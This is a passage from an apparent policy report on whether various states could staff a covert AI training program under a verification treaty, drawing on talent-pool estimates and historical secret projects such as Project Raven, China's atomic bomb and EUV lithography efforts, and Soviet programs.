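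The American contractors were supposed to train Emiratis to run the unit themselves. Within months, the Americans concluded that they would have to take the lead. A trainer reported that one student had "lost interest" and another was struggling with the technology. After a change of contractor, the number of Americans grew from about a dozen to as many as 40, and they soon held almost every key position. To stay within American law, they prepared each intrusion and left the final keystroke to an Emirati colleague. Today's graduates should do better than the trainees of 2008, who had no local AI university, but Raven shows that a plan to train citizens can turn into lasting dependence on foreigners.

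The press first described the project in January 2019, more than ten years after it began, but the US government knew about the work for much of that time. The State Department licensed the American contractor in 2010 and again in 2014, and Clarke says that the department and the National Security Agency (NSA) approved the original plan. (The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions.) The licenses did not allow the hacking of Americans, but some staff helped with it anyway. During those years the project was secret mainly from its targets and the public, and its employees believed that their own government approved.

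The years after 2015 are a better comparison with a covert AI program. Late that year, the Emirates canceled the American contract and gave the work to a local company, DarkMatter. The head of the American firm warned his staff that anyone who stayed would no longer have authorization. More than a dozen stayed. DarkMatter hid the project even from some of its own executives, yet within about three years it was in the news. One of Reuters's sources was Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst who had objected when she learned that the unit was spying on Americans. A federal grand jury was also investigating, and in 2021 three former operatives agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges.

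Three years would be long enough to train a frontier model, so a program could finish before anyone exposed it. DeepSeek's final run for V3 took about two months, and preparation might add a year or two. But a program of 300 people would be about twenty times the size of the American group that stayed, and Raven's staff had no treaty verifier offering them asylum or a reward. Raven also lasted as long as it did partly because its members could work in small teams, each with its own targets. Training a single model requires more people to know the purpose of the whole project.

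A Gulf government might instead mislead its foreign staff. Several Raven recruits had doubts about working for a foreign spy service, but decided it must be legitimate because respected American security figures were involved. Jonathan Cole, who joined in 2014, believed the mission had Washington's approval, and told Reuters, "I made some assumptions." Foreign engineers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could make similar assumptions if their managers told them the treaty's inspectors had approved the project. They would know how many chips their model was using, but not whether the government had declared the project. A treaty body could make this deception harder by publishing a list of approved training runs that any employee could check.

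## South Korea, Britain, France, India, Israel and Russia

Unlike the Gulf states, South Korea, Britain, France, India, Israel and Russia have trained their own scientists and engineers for generations. They differ in how many work on AI and how many of those stay at home. The Economist's chart of lead authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference by place of work shows 244 in South Korea, 230 in Britain, 103 in France, 76 in Israel, 28 in India and 10 in Russia. Like the Gulf figures, these depend on matching two separate lists in order.

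The chart leaves out co-authors. The Economist's sample of 600 papers had almost 4,000 authors, or about 6.6 per paper, so multiplying each country's count by 6.6 gives a rough estimate of its author places.

| | Lead authors, 2025 | All author places (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 244 | 1,600 |
| Britain | 230 | 1,500 |
| France | 103 | 700 |
| Israel | 76 | 500 |
| India | 28 | 200 |
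| Russia | 10 | 70 |

The table counts some people more than once and includes students and foreigners, but it misses engineers who never publish. The Bank of Korea counted anyone with skills in fields such as deep learning, big data or cloud computing, and found about 57,000 in South Korea, 70,000 in France and 110,000 in Britain, according to The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025). These three countries should therefore be able to recruit the 270 ordinary researchers and engineers of a middle-sized program without much trouble, but the 30 veterans of large training runs would be harder to find.

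### South Korea's contest for a national model

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a competition to build a language model independent of foreign labs, with a target of about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe it as a tournament in which the state gives every team chips, data and money for researchers, and drops the weakest about every six months.

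Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the science ministry chose five, led by the search company Naver, the mobile operator SK Telecom, LG's AI laboratory, NC AI (from a video-game company) and the start-up Upstage. Judges then scored the five, giving up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for user tests.

The first round, in January 2026, eliminated NC AI and Naver. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reported the ministry's explanation that Naver had fine-tuned existing overseas models instead of training its own. Kan and colleagues give a narrower account, in which Naver used parts of Alibaba's Qwen to process images and sound. These parts are separate networks that feed into the main language model. If that is right, Naver's elimination isn't evidence that its engineers couldn't train a model.

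The ministry then reopened applications to fill the gap. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all declined, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). In February the ministry picked Motif Technologies, a start-up barely a year old, whose partners included KAIST, a leading science university.

Motif lost its place in August, despite having the best benchmark results of the four teams. The ministry said that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index and was the strongest from outside the United States and China (The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026)). Officials marked it down for usability, and the company filed an objection.

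| Team | Model | Index score | People credited or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 14 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 52 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 43 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | no figure |

By then the government had decided the contest was too small. Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gap with the best models had widened since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion*). The ministry will still choose two winners in February 2027, but it also plans to start a separate frontier program in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money. Most of that would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and companies would have to match the state's investment (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The National Assembly has not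 yet approved the budget.

The new program would give South Korean engineers experience with larger training runs than the contest has given them. In the first round, the state rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100s and divided them among three teams. Motif had 768 of a newer chip. These engineers have so far worked at or just below the scale needed to count as large-run experience.

### The Korean engineers

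SK Telecom's team is small and stable. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 contributors, three of them in business and compliance. Thirty-five of the 43 had also worked on the company's previous model, which has 519 billion parameters. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits 60 people for that model. All but two of the 43 names look Korean, which is weak evidence of citizenship.

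Upstage has more links abroad. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits 52 people, of whom 40 work for the company, nine for Korean universities and three for New York University or Stanford. In the first round, the government offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit from overseas, and only Upstage accepted. The other teams may have thought their own staff were good enough, or that $1.4 million was too little to compete with American salaries.

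None of these lists gives degrees or nationalities, so the number of home-trained engineers is unknown. Lim Jeong-hwan, who runs Motif, has a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford. He later worked at Samsung and a Korean games company, according to Dong-Ilbo's *모티프 임정환 대표* (2026).

Motif is the most relevant case for headcount. In July Lim said he had 25 staff, five of whom were directly building the language model. *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프* (Seo, 2026) reports that in November he put the model-development team at 14 and said it had been the same size during the contest. The figure of five may cover only the text model, since the company also builds image and video models. Lim has a commercial interest in making the team sound small, but even 14 is far below the low estimate of 100 people for a covert program.

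This was possible partly because Motif grew out of Moreh, a company that writes software for AI computing clusters, and so started with people who understood the infrastructure. Motif also used published research. *Motif 3* (2026), its technical paper, describes a design that combines the company's own ideas with methods published by DeepSeek and Alibaba. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost at about $15 million, including experiments. A state content with a model somewhat behind the best might therefore manage with far fewer than 100 people. But Motif has not shown that 14 people can reach the frontier, and Lim estimates that Google has 30 to 50 research leads and core engineers on its text models alone.

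SK Telecom's two lists (excluding business staff), Upstage's employees and Motif's 14 add up to about 120 people. If LG and Naver each have another 50, a guess based on the other lists, the total is about 220. If one third of them have something close to large-run experience, as guessed for the Chinese and American labs, that is between 40 and 70 South Koreans.

South Korea loses some of its AI talent to other countries, but not enough to greatly reduce its ability to staff a program. About 11,000 of its AI workers, or 16 percent, were abroad in 2024. AI skills raise a salary by only 6 percent in South Korea, against 25 percent in the United States. South Korea ranked 35th of the 38 OECD countries for net AI migration that year (The Asia Business Daily's *The More Capable, the More They Leave*), but its net loss was only 0.36 per 10,000 people. Only 11.5 percent of new engineering PhDs planned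 to move abroad (Yoon (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea*). The Bank of Korea's figures come from online profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, so they may miss engineers without one.

Foreigners could identify most of the experienced engineers from the contributor lists. The American company Nvidia also examined Motif closely before announcing in November that it would invest. The press covered the contest, including rejected companies' disputes over the results. A covert program would have to prevent these disclosures.

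### Britain and France without their foreign staff

Britain has far more experience with large training runs than South Korea, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Many of the people with that experience are not British. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), on a family of Google's open models, lists Demis Hassabis, the British co-founder of DeepMind, as a contributor, but gives no nationality or office for anyone.

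British policy has encouraged this mixture. Since leaving the European Union, Britain has remained a net importer of AI talent through a series of visas for skilled foreigners, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Talent Now Key to National Competitiveness*. This helps British industry but not a program open only to citizens.

The number of British veterans can only be estimated. Google's counts for its Gemini models range from 1,135 to more than 3,000 people. If a third of them work in Britain, a third of those have large-run experience, and 40 percent of those are British, as in the estimate for American labs, that leaves between 50 and 130 people. All three shares are guesses, and the first is the weakest. British engineers at other companies' London offices and in California would add to the total.

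A middle-sized program would have to recruit about 25 to 60 percent of that group. The other 270 people would be easier to find. If 40 percent of Britain's 110,000 people with AI skills are citizens, the program would need about one in 160 of those citizens.

Google's ownership of DeepMind creates a further problem. If the British government asked DeepMind engineers to work on a secret model, they could not do it at DeepMind, because Google is American and would notice how its chips were being used. The engineers would have to resign, and their American colleagues would know how good they were.

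France could more easily use an existing company. Mistral, in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of open models, and its three founders are French. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's Paris laboratory, where they helped build the first Llama model. As with Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, an American company gave local researchers experience they could take to a domestic start-up.

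Mistral doesn't publish the nationalities of its staff. It would have about 28 French veterans if its model team is about as large as the 168-person team behind Kimi K2, a third of the team has experience with large training runs, and half of those veterans are French. The half is a guess, set slightly above the American share because French founders started the company in Paris. Meta and Google employ other French veterans at their Paris laboratories. France could spare ten veterans for a small program, but a middle-sized one would take nearly all of Mistral's, and the company's products would soon suffer.

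### India's AI researchers are mostly abroad

India trains many AI researchers but employs few, the opposite of Britain's problem. MacroPolo found that nearly all the Indian graduates in its 2019 conference sample had gone abroad. In its 2022 sample, about a fifth worked in India.

The 2025 counts suggest that little has changed. Indians made up 11 percent of authors at American institutions in 2019. If their share has fallen in proportion with the combined share of all countries outside China and America, it is now about 8 percent, or roughly 140 of the 1,810 lead authors working in the United States. That is five times the total number of lead authors working in India, including any foreigners there. This estimate excludes Indians in Canada, Britain and Singapore.

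Few AI specialists move to India. Boston Consulting Group's 2025 figures, reported by The Asia Business Daily, put the country's retention rate for incoming AI talent at only 0.5, between South Korea's 0.4 and China's 0.6.

The Indian government is trying to build the experience the country lacks. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, subsidizes chips for companies and universities. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model, and promised it about 4,000 Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger about a third the size of Motif 3. The mission also supports BharatGen, a project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay to build models for Indian languages. A team that has used 4,000 chips has large-run experience by this report's definition, so Sarvam may already employ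 ten or more people who could lead a small program.

Good engineers are less of a constraint. India's software and IT services industry employs more than five million people. Schons and colleagues estimated that one in 2,900 employees at consulting firms could do machine-learning research. At that rate, the Indian industry would have about 1,700 such people, though the true number is probably lower because many of its companies do no machine learning.

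India would have to bring experienced people home from American labs to staff a middle-sized program. India doesn't allow dual citizenship, so those who have become Americans are no longer Indian citizens. The rest would have to leave jobs at the companies that foreign monitors watch most closely.

### Israel and Russia

Israel and Russia both have long experience of keeping technical work secret. Israel conscripts most of its young people, and Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, selects some of the most gifted teenagers and trains them as programmers and analysts. Many then join or found technology companies while remaining reservists. The state therefore knows who many of its best young engineers are, has vetted them, and can call them up without advertising jobs.

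The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 had been training a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications, with help from reservists who had worked for American technology companies. This is a rare example of a state moving citizens with commercial AI experience into classified work on its own model. It was not a frontier model, and the project didn't stay secret, partly because a former intelligence official had discussed it at a public conference.

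Israel is limited by the size of its talent pool, with about ten million people and perhaps 500 conference-author places. A program that needed 90 researchers and engineers would take the equivalent of one in six of those places, and one that needed 270 would take more than half. AI21 Labs, near Tel Aviv, has trained its own large language models, so ten seems a reasonable guess for the number of Israelis with that experience. Israel also loses talent to other countries, and AI Matters lists it among the OECD countries with the worst net migration of AI talent in 2023.

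Russia's count of ten lead authors probably understates its ability, because the war has made it harder for Russian scientists to travel and publish with Westerners. But emigration has certainly reduced that ability. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not come back. When the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest search company, sold its Russian business in 2024, it kept an AI cloud company abroad, now called Nebius, with more than a thousand staff. Many are engineers who used to work for Yandex in Russia, and they could tell a foreign monitor a lot about the colleagues who stayed.

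Russia still has people who can train large models. Yandex published a model with 100 billion parameters in June 2022 after training it for 65 days on 800 Nvidia chips. Sber, a state-controlled bank, released a version of its GigaChat with about 700 billion parameters in late 2025. Western export controls since 2022 have left both companies short of advanced chips, so their engineers get less practice than their Chinese counterparts. If Sber and Yandex together have a few dozen engineers with experience training such models, a secret program could recruit ten of them, though it might struggle to get the thousands of chips they would need.

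### Who could fill the posts

All the figures in this table are estimates from the assumptions above, and those for India, Israel and Russia are little more than guesses.

| | Citizens with large-run experience, or close to it | Middle program (300 people, 30 with experience) | Low program (100 people, 10 with experience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 50–130 | Yes, with a quarter to 60 percent of them | Yes |
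| South Korea | 40–70 | Yes, with about half or more of them | Yes |
| France | about 30 | No, it would need nearly all of them | Yes |
| India | 10–30 at home | No, without recalling people from abroad | Probably |
| Israel | 10–30 | No | Probably |
| Russia | 10–40 | No | Perhaps |

Of the six, only Britain and South Korea could fill the middle headcount from citizens alone, and both would have to strip their leading labs of staff to do it. France, India and Israel could fill at most the low headcount, as could Russia if enough of its experienced engineers have stayed. South Korea's position should improve fastest, because its frontier program would let its engineers train models on 10,000 chips from 2027.

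## How China staffed its atomic bomb and its secret lithography project

In January 1955, Mao Zedong authorized a full-scale nuclear weapons program. China had few physicists, none of whom had built a bomb, but it tested one less than ten years later. Since about 2019, the government has also been secretly developing the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both programs relied at first on a few experts who had learned their skills abroad.

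### The scientists who came home

In 1999 the government gave medals to 23 scientists for their work on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, the first missiles and the first satellite. Nineteen of them had studied abroad: ten in the United States, five in Britain, two in Germany, one in France and one in the Soviet Union. Two more had worked abroad, Chen Fangyun at a British radio company and Zhou Guangzhao at an international physics institute in Dubna, near Moscow. Only the nuclear physicist Yu Min and the space physicist Qian Ji had trained entirely in China. But the medals went to leaders, so the list doesn't show where the thousands of people under them had trained.

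The best known of the 23, Qian Xuesen, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials suspected him of communist ties and withdrew his security clearance, then kept him from leaving the country for five years. Dan Kimball, the Navy's under secretary, reportedly said that Qian was worth several divisions of troops and that he would rather shoot him than let him go. The US government allowed Qian to leave in August 1955, just after China had freed 11 captured American airmen. He later led China's missile program.

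Others returned sooner and with less trouble. Deng Jiaxian, who later led the theoretical work on the bomb, sailed home in 1950, days after receiving his doctorate from Purdue. Zhu Guangya had gone to Michigan in 1946 with instructions to learn how to make atomic bombs. After the Communists took power, he drafted an open letter, signed by 52 people, urging Chinese students in America to come home. He was teaching at Peking University four days after his own return.

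Many of their classmates stayed in America. Wang (2010) argues that both those who stayed and those who returned helped Americanize international science. Those who stayed knew which classmates had gone home and what each was good at.

### Soviet help and its end

None of the returnees had built a reactor or a weapon in China, so the government turned to the Soviet Union. In an October 1957 agreement, Moscow promised China a short-range missile and a prototype atomic bomb. By mid-1958 a research reactor and a particle accelerator from the Soviets were running near Beijing. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Soviet delegation came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain to Chinese scientists how a nuclear weapon is made, and Soviet engineers helped build a weapons research base in Qinghai province, modeled on a Soviet closed city.

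The agreement began to break down in June 1959. The Soviets never delivered the bomb or any of the key components for a planned plutonium complex (Burr and Richelson 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). In mid-1960 Moscow recalled more than 1,400 advisers and technicians from projects across China. According to Chinese histories, 233 of them had been working in the nuclear industry.

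By then the Chinese had learned enough to continue. The April 1962 *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* concluded that the program had depended heavily on Soviet help, but that even a complete halt to that help would probably not have forced China to abandon it. The program had needed foreign experts for about five years, and it finished its first bomb four years after they left.

### Adding home-trained staff

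The returnees spent much of the 1950s teaching. Qian Sanqiang, who had a French doctorate, directed the institute that ran China's first reactor and trained many of the country's nuclear researchers there. In 1955 the government opened a nuclear training unit at Peking University and filled it with selected physics students from other universities.

Deng started the theoretical work on the bomb in 1958 with 28 new graduates. According to Chinese accounts, they had to calculate the pressure that conventional explosives would create in the bomb's core. Their answer disagreed with a Soviet adviser's figure, so they repeated the calculation nine times, largely on hand-operated machines, and kept getting much the same result. In 1961 Zhou Guangzhao, newly back from Dubna, calculated the most energy the explosives could deliver and showed that the Soviet figure was too high. The graduates' work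 was correct, but they needed an experienced physicist to confirm it.

Scientists trained in China had reached the top of the program by the mid-1960s. Yu Min, who had never studied or worked abroad, devised the main design idea for the hydrogen bomb. China tested it in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb.

Reliance on returnees later became a weakness. During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966, many people treated foreign-trained researchers as spies. In 1968 Red Guards beat to death Yao Tongbin, a missile engineer with a doctorate from Birmingham. By September 1971 the authorities had persecuted more than 4,000 staff at the Qinghai weapons center and executed five. Premier Zhou Enlai had put Qian Xuesen and a few others on a list of people to protect.

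### How the scientists disappeared

Wang Ganchang had a doctorate from Berlin and had led the team that discovered a new antiparticle. When the government asked him to help lead the bomb program, he agreed and took the name Wang Jing. According to a Chinese newspaper profile by 毛 (2025), his real name disappeared from the scientific world for 17 years. In 1958, Deng told his wife that he was changing jobs and could not say where he was going or what he would do.

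The government hid the sites as well as the people. It did not announce the new research institutes or hold opening ceremonies at the plants. Burr and Richelson, drawing partly on John Lewis and Xue Litai's history *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), write that even people inside the program generally used code names or dull titles for its facilities. The plutonium complex at Jiuquan, for example, was called Plant 404.

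Wang's disappearance was a clue. He had worked at Dubna until 1960, and his colleagues there could have noticed that a physicist at the height of his career had stopped publishing. But China had few scientific contacts with the West, and its contacts with the Soviet bloc shrank after the split with Moscow, so outsiders could explain his silence in many ways.

### What Washington knew before the test

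The existence of China's bomb program was never much of a secret. In January 1960, a CIA scientific digest (1960) noted that an American magazine was already predicting a Chinese bomb within two years. American analysts wanted to know where the facilities were and when China would be ready.

The analysts got most of their information from aerial and satellite photographs. Taiwanese pilots flew American U-2 spy planes over the mainland, and American satellites completed 24 successful missions between January 1961 and June 1963. Human sources and intercepted messages had produced little specific information by the time Kennedy took office. Even with good photographs, the analysts often misjudged what they saw.

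| Site | What American analysts thought | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou | Photographed in 1959 but not recognized as an enrichment plant by April 1962. In July 1963 they expected no weapons-grade uranium before 1966 | A plant that had made enough uranium for a bomb by January 1964 |
| Baotou | A plutonium reactor, found in March 1963 | A factory for nuclear fuel components |
| Lop Nur | Photographed in December 1961 but not recognized until summer 1964 | The test site |

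The April 1962 entry comes from Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. The Lanzhou forecast comes from the July 1963 *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, which acknowledged substantial gaps and did not rule out a Chinese test "at any time." Taiwan's intelligence services believed the Lanzhou plant was already active in 1963, but Washington seems to have ignored them.

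According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the CIA called Lop Nur "almost certainly" a test site in August 1964 and said it could be ready within two months, but expected China to wait until after the end of the year. The State Department thought a test might come sooner and announced it on September 29. China exploded the bomb on October 16. American officials had expected a plutonium bomb and were startled when air samples showed that it used enriched uranium.

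The 1963 estimate describes buildings, power lines and crates of missiles in detail, but its main comment on the Chinese staff is that China had "relatively few top-flight scientists." The names of many leaders would have been easy to find. American universities had taught ten of the 23 future medalists, and the US government had held one of them for five years. The physicist Chen Ning Yang, a childhood friend of Deng's, later recalled that after the 1964 test, American newspapers repeatedly named Deng as a leader of the program. But analysts had no way to interview these scientists or follow them to work, and they could not learn from a list of names where the uranium came from.

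Gaps in the evidence also made it harder to act. Kennedy's advisers considered sabotage and air strikes, but a State Department study of April 1964 concluded that such action would not be worth the consequences. The study noted that a strike could miss important facilities and that China would rebuild (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*).

### The lithography project in Shenzhen

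Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they make by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, at around $250 million each. It built its first working prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, and the Dutch government blocks such sales under American pressure.

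Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the project, who said that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine by early 2025. The central government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

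The key people were former ASML engineers. The project favored recently retired, Chinese-born staff, who had the knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints than people still employed. The sources said reverse-engineering the machine without these veterans would have been nearly impossible. In 2019, China had begun aggressively recruiting chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Two other sources said some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports, although China forbids dual citizenship.

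Recent graduates do much of the remaining work. About 100 of them take apart components from lithography machines and try to reassemble them, while a camera over each desk films the work. Anyone who succeeds gets a bonus.

One ASML veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the project, he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and his managers told him to call these colleagues by their false names. Nobody outside the project was supposed to know what the team was building or even that its members were there. At Huawei, employees on chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and each team knows little about the others.

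False names could hide the veterans from the graduates and from anyone who got hold of a staff list. But the veterans could still recognize each other, because they had all worked for the only company in the world that makes the machine. A defector among them could identify many of the rest.

The project also left traces outside the compound. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, moved to an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Huawei recruiters had approached ASML employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. ASML had the best list of people capable of the work, but it did not know where they all were, partly because European privacy law limits how far an employer can track former staff.

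### How far the project got

The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The machine nearly fills a factory floor and still lacks mirrors as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer.

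Reuters' account of the machine rests mainly on two unnamed people, and neither the Chinese government nor Huawei responded to Reuters. The recruitment drive is better documented because reporters also checked government policy documents and patent filings. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls the prototype a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts, but bases this on how hard such a machine is to build and cites nobody who has seen it. According to both accounts, the machine had made no chips.

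Later reports describe slow progress. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reported in June that people in the industry had ridiculed a rumor of an ASML EUV machine in China. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt light source, compared with several hundred watts in ASML's machines, and is still years from a usable product, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The start-up has no known connection to the Shenzhen laboratory. By October 2026 China was publicly promoting a breakthrough in EUV, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, judged that it was still far behind ASML.

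Reuters published its report on December 17, 2025, about six years after the recruitment drive began and within a year of the prototype's completion. Foreign governments may have known earlier. Dutch intelligence had warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. One China watcher quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) suggested that the affair was a massive security failure by the Dutch authorities.

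### The two programs against the three tests

| | Atomic bomb, 1955–1964 | Lithography, about 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough capable nationals | Not at home. Returnees and Soviet advisers trained new graduates | Not at home. Veterans of ASML joined local engineers and graduates |
| Nationals unknown abroad | No for most leaders, yes for most of the graduates | No for the ASML veterans, yes for most of the graduates |
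| Gathered and kept quiet unnoticed | Existence known early, progress largely hidden | Hidden from the public for up to six years, until insiders talked |

Neither program could have filled its leading posts with people unknown abroad. Both still hid a great deal, because foreigners who knew the leaders' names did not know where they worked or how much progress they had made. But China was not breaking an agreement in either case. No foreign inspector had the right to ask for an interview with Wang Ganchang, and no treaty body could offer asylum to the people who spoke to Reuters. Under a treaty with such rights, the disappearance of a well-known scientist would give a verifier a reason to demand an explanation.

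### How far the comparison with AI holds

A covert AI program would also need a few experienced people to direct many capable newcomers, and the state could choose both groups. The ratio of veterans to others in Shenzhen may be similar to the 30 to 270 in the middle estimate, although nobody has published the number of ASML veterans.

China has less need to bring experts home for AI than it had for the bomb or lithography. Its companies already train large models, and DeepSeek has done so with a staff trained mostly in China. Published methods and openly released models give newcomers far more to work with than a secondhand lithography machine does. An AI program could therefore reach its goal much sooner than either of those projects did, leaving less time for leaks. It would also have 300 people, far fewer than the thousands of engineers around the Shenzhen project.

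In the 1950s, the state employed nearly all of China's physicists and could transfer them to the bomb project. Today's AI engineers work mostly for private companies, whose investors, rivals and customers follow who joins and who leaves. Private ownership doesn't rule out secret state work, since Huawei is also private and has taken a central part in the lithography project. But Huawei had years of practice working under American sanctions, and it publishes much less about its chip work than DeepSeek does about its models.

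Scientists who have published are harder to hide now than they were in Mao's China. Wang Ganchang had published important work, but in 1962 a foreigner would have had to ask around among physicists to learn what had become of him. An analyst can now search thousands of AI papers in minutes and see which names have stopped appearing. Mao's government let very few scientists travel, so their absence from conferences was unremarkable, whereas China's present travel approval system for AI staff mainly covers prominent people. The 28 graduates who joined Deng in 1958 are the closer model for a covert program, because few people abroad had heard of them when they started.

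## How other secret weapons programs were staffed and discovered

China's bomb designers included graduates who were unknown abroad. Other states that built weapons in secret relied on refugees, students returning from Western universities, or a single engineer who had worked for a relevant European firm. Outsiders discovered the Manhattan Project, the Soviet biological weapons program and the nuclear programs of Iraq, Pakistan and Libya in different ways. The Soviet, Iraqi and Libyan governments were breaking agreements they had signed, as a state with a covert AI program would be.

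### Refugees, spies and missing papers

The United States started the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Enrico Fermi, who had fled Italy, led the team that built the first reactor. Hans Bethe, who had fled Germany, ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. But refugees were a small minority of a workforce that passed 100,000 in 1944. Most workers were Americans who built or ran the uranium and plutonium factories, and few of them knew what the factories were for.

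The American public learned of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, but the Soviet government had known for years. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported on the British and American work shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, before the project formally existed.

The Soviet Union later received reports from inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and became a British citizen in 1942. He reached Los Alamos with a British team in 1944, and the next year he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on Britain's checks on him. He confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet messages. A rule admitting only American citizens would have excluded Fuchs but not Theodore Hall,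 a physicist born in New York, who offered the Soviets information from Los Alamos when he was about 19.

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, worked out that a secret bomb project existed without any access to it. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and announced it in an American journal. In 1942 Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

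Flerov was right that physicists in the United States were holding back papers on fission, as they had agreed to do in 1940. Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet bomb project, later said that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the remark from a history by the American weapons scientist Herbert York. Golovin may overstate the effect of this silence, because Soviet spies had already reported the Western work. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, says that both scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small program in late 1942 or early 1943.

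Flerov could not tell from the journals where the work was going on or how far it had got. Merkulov (1944), then head of state security, wrote in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* that his service was still seeking more detailed information about uranium work abroad.

Flerov's method also depends on a field whose members normally publish. Foreign researchers would notice if several Chinese AI labs stopped publishing at once, but they would learn little if the leading American labs published even less than they do now. A program staffed by graduates who had never published would cause no drop in publications for them to notice.

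### Biopreparat's home-trained scientists

The Soviet Union later ran a program of its own that was far better hidden. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization that made medicines and vaccines, developed biological weapons alongside the military's institutes. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand the program to between 1969 and 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, but it kept developing them for another 20 years.

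The usual staff figures for the Soviet bioweapons program come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives his count of some 40,000 people at Biopreparat, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers. Alibek thought that about 15,000 more worked at the defense ministry's institutes and about 10,000 for the agriculture ministry, and he put the whole program at about 70,000. Biopreparat did employ tens of thousands of people, but the exact number rests largely on his account. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens, the group with the rarest skills, at only 1,000 to 2,000, which is still several times the 300 people in the middle version of a covert AI program.

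Almost all of these people trained in the Soviet Union. Alibek studied medicine in Tomsk, and Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, studied physics in Leningrad. Soviet biology lagged behind the West's, and Zilinskas thinks that some scientists promoted biological weapons partly to get money for modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to win over the political leadership, reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

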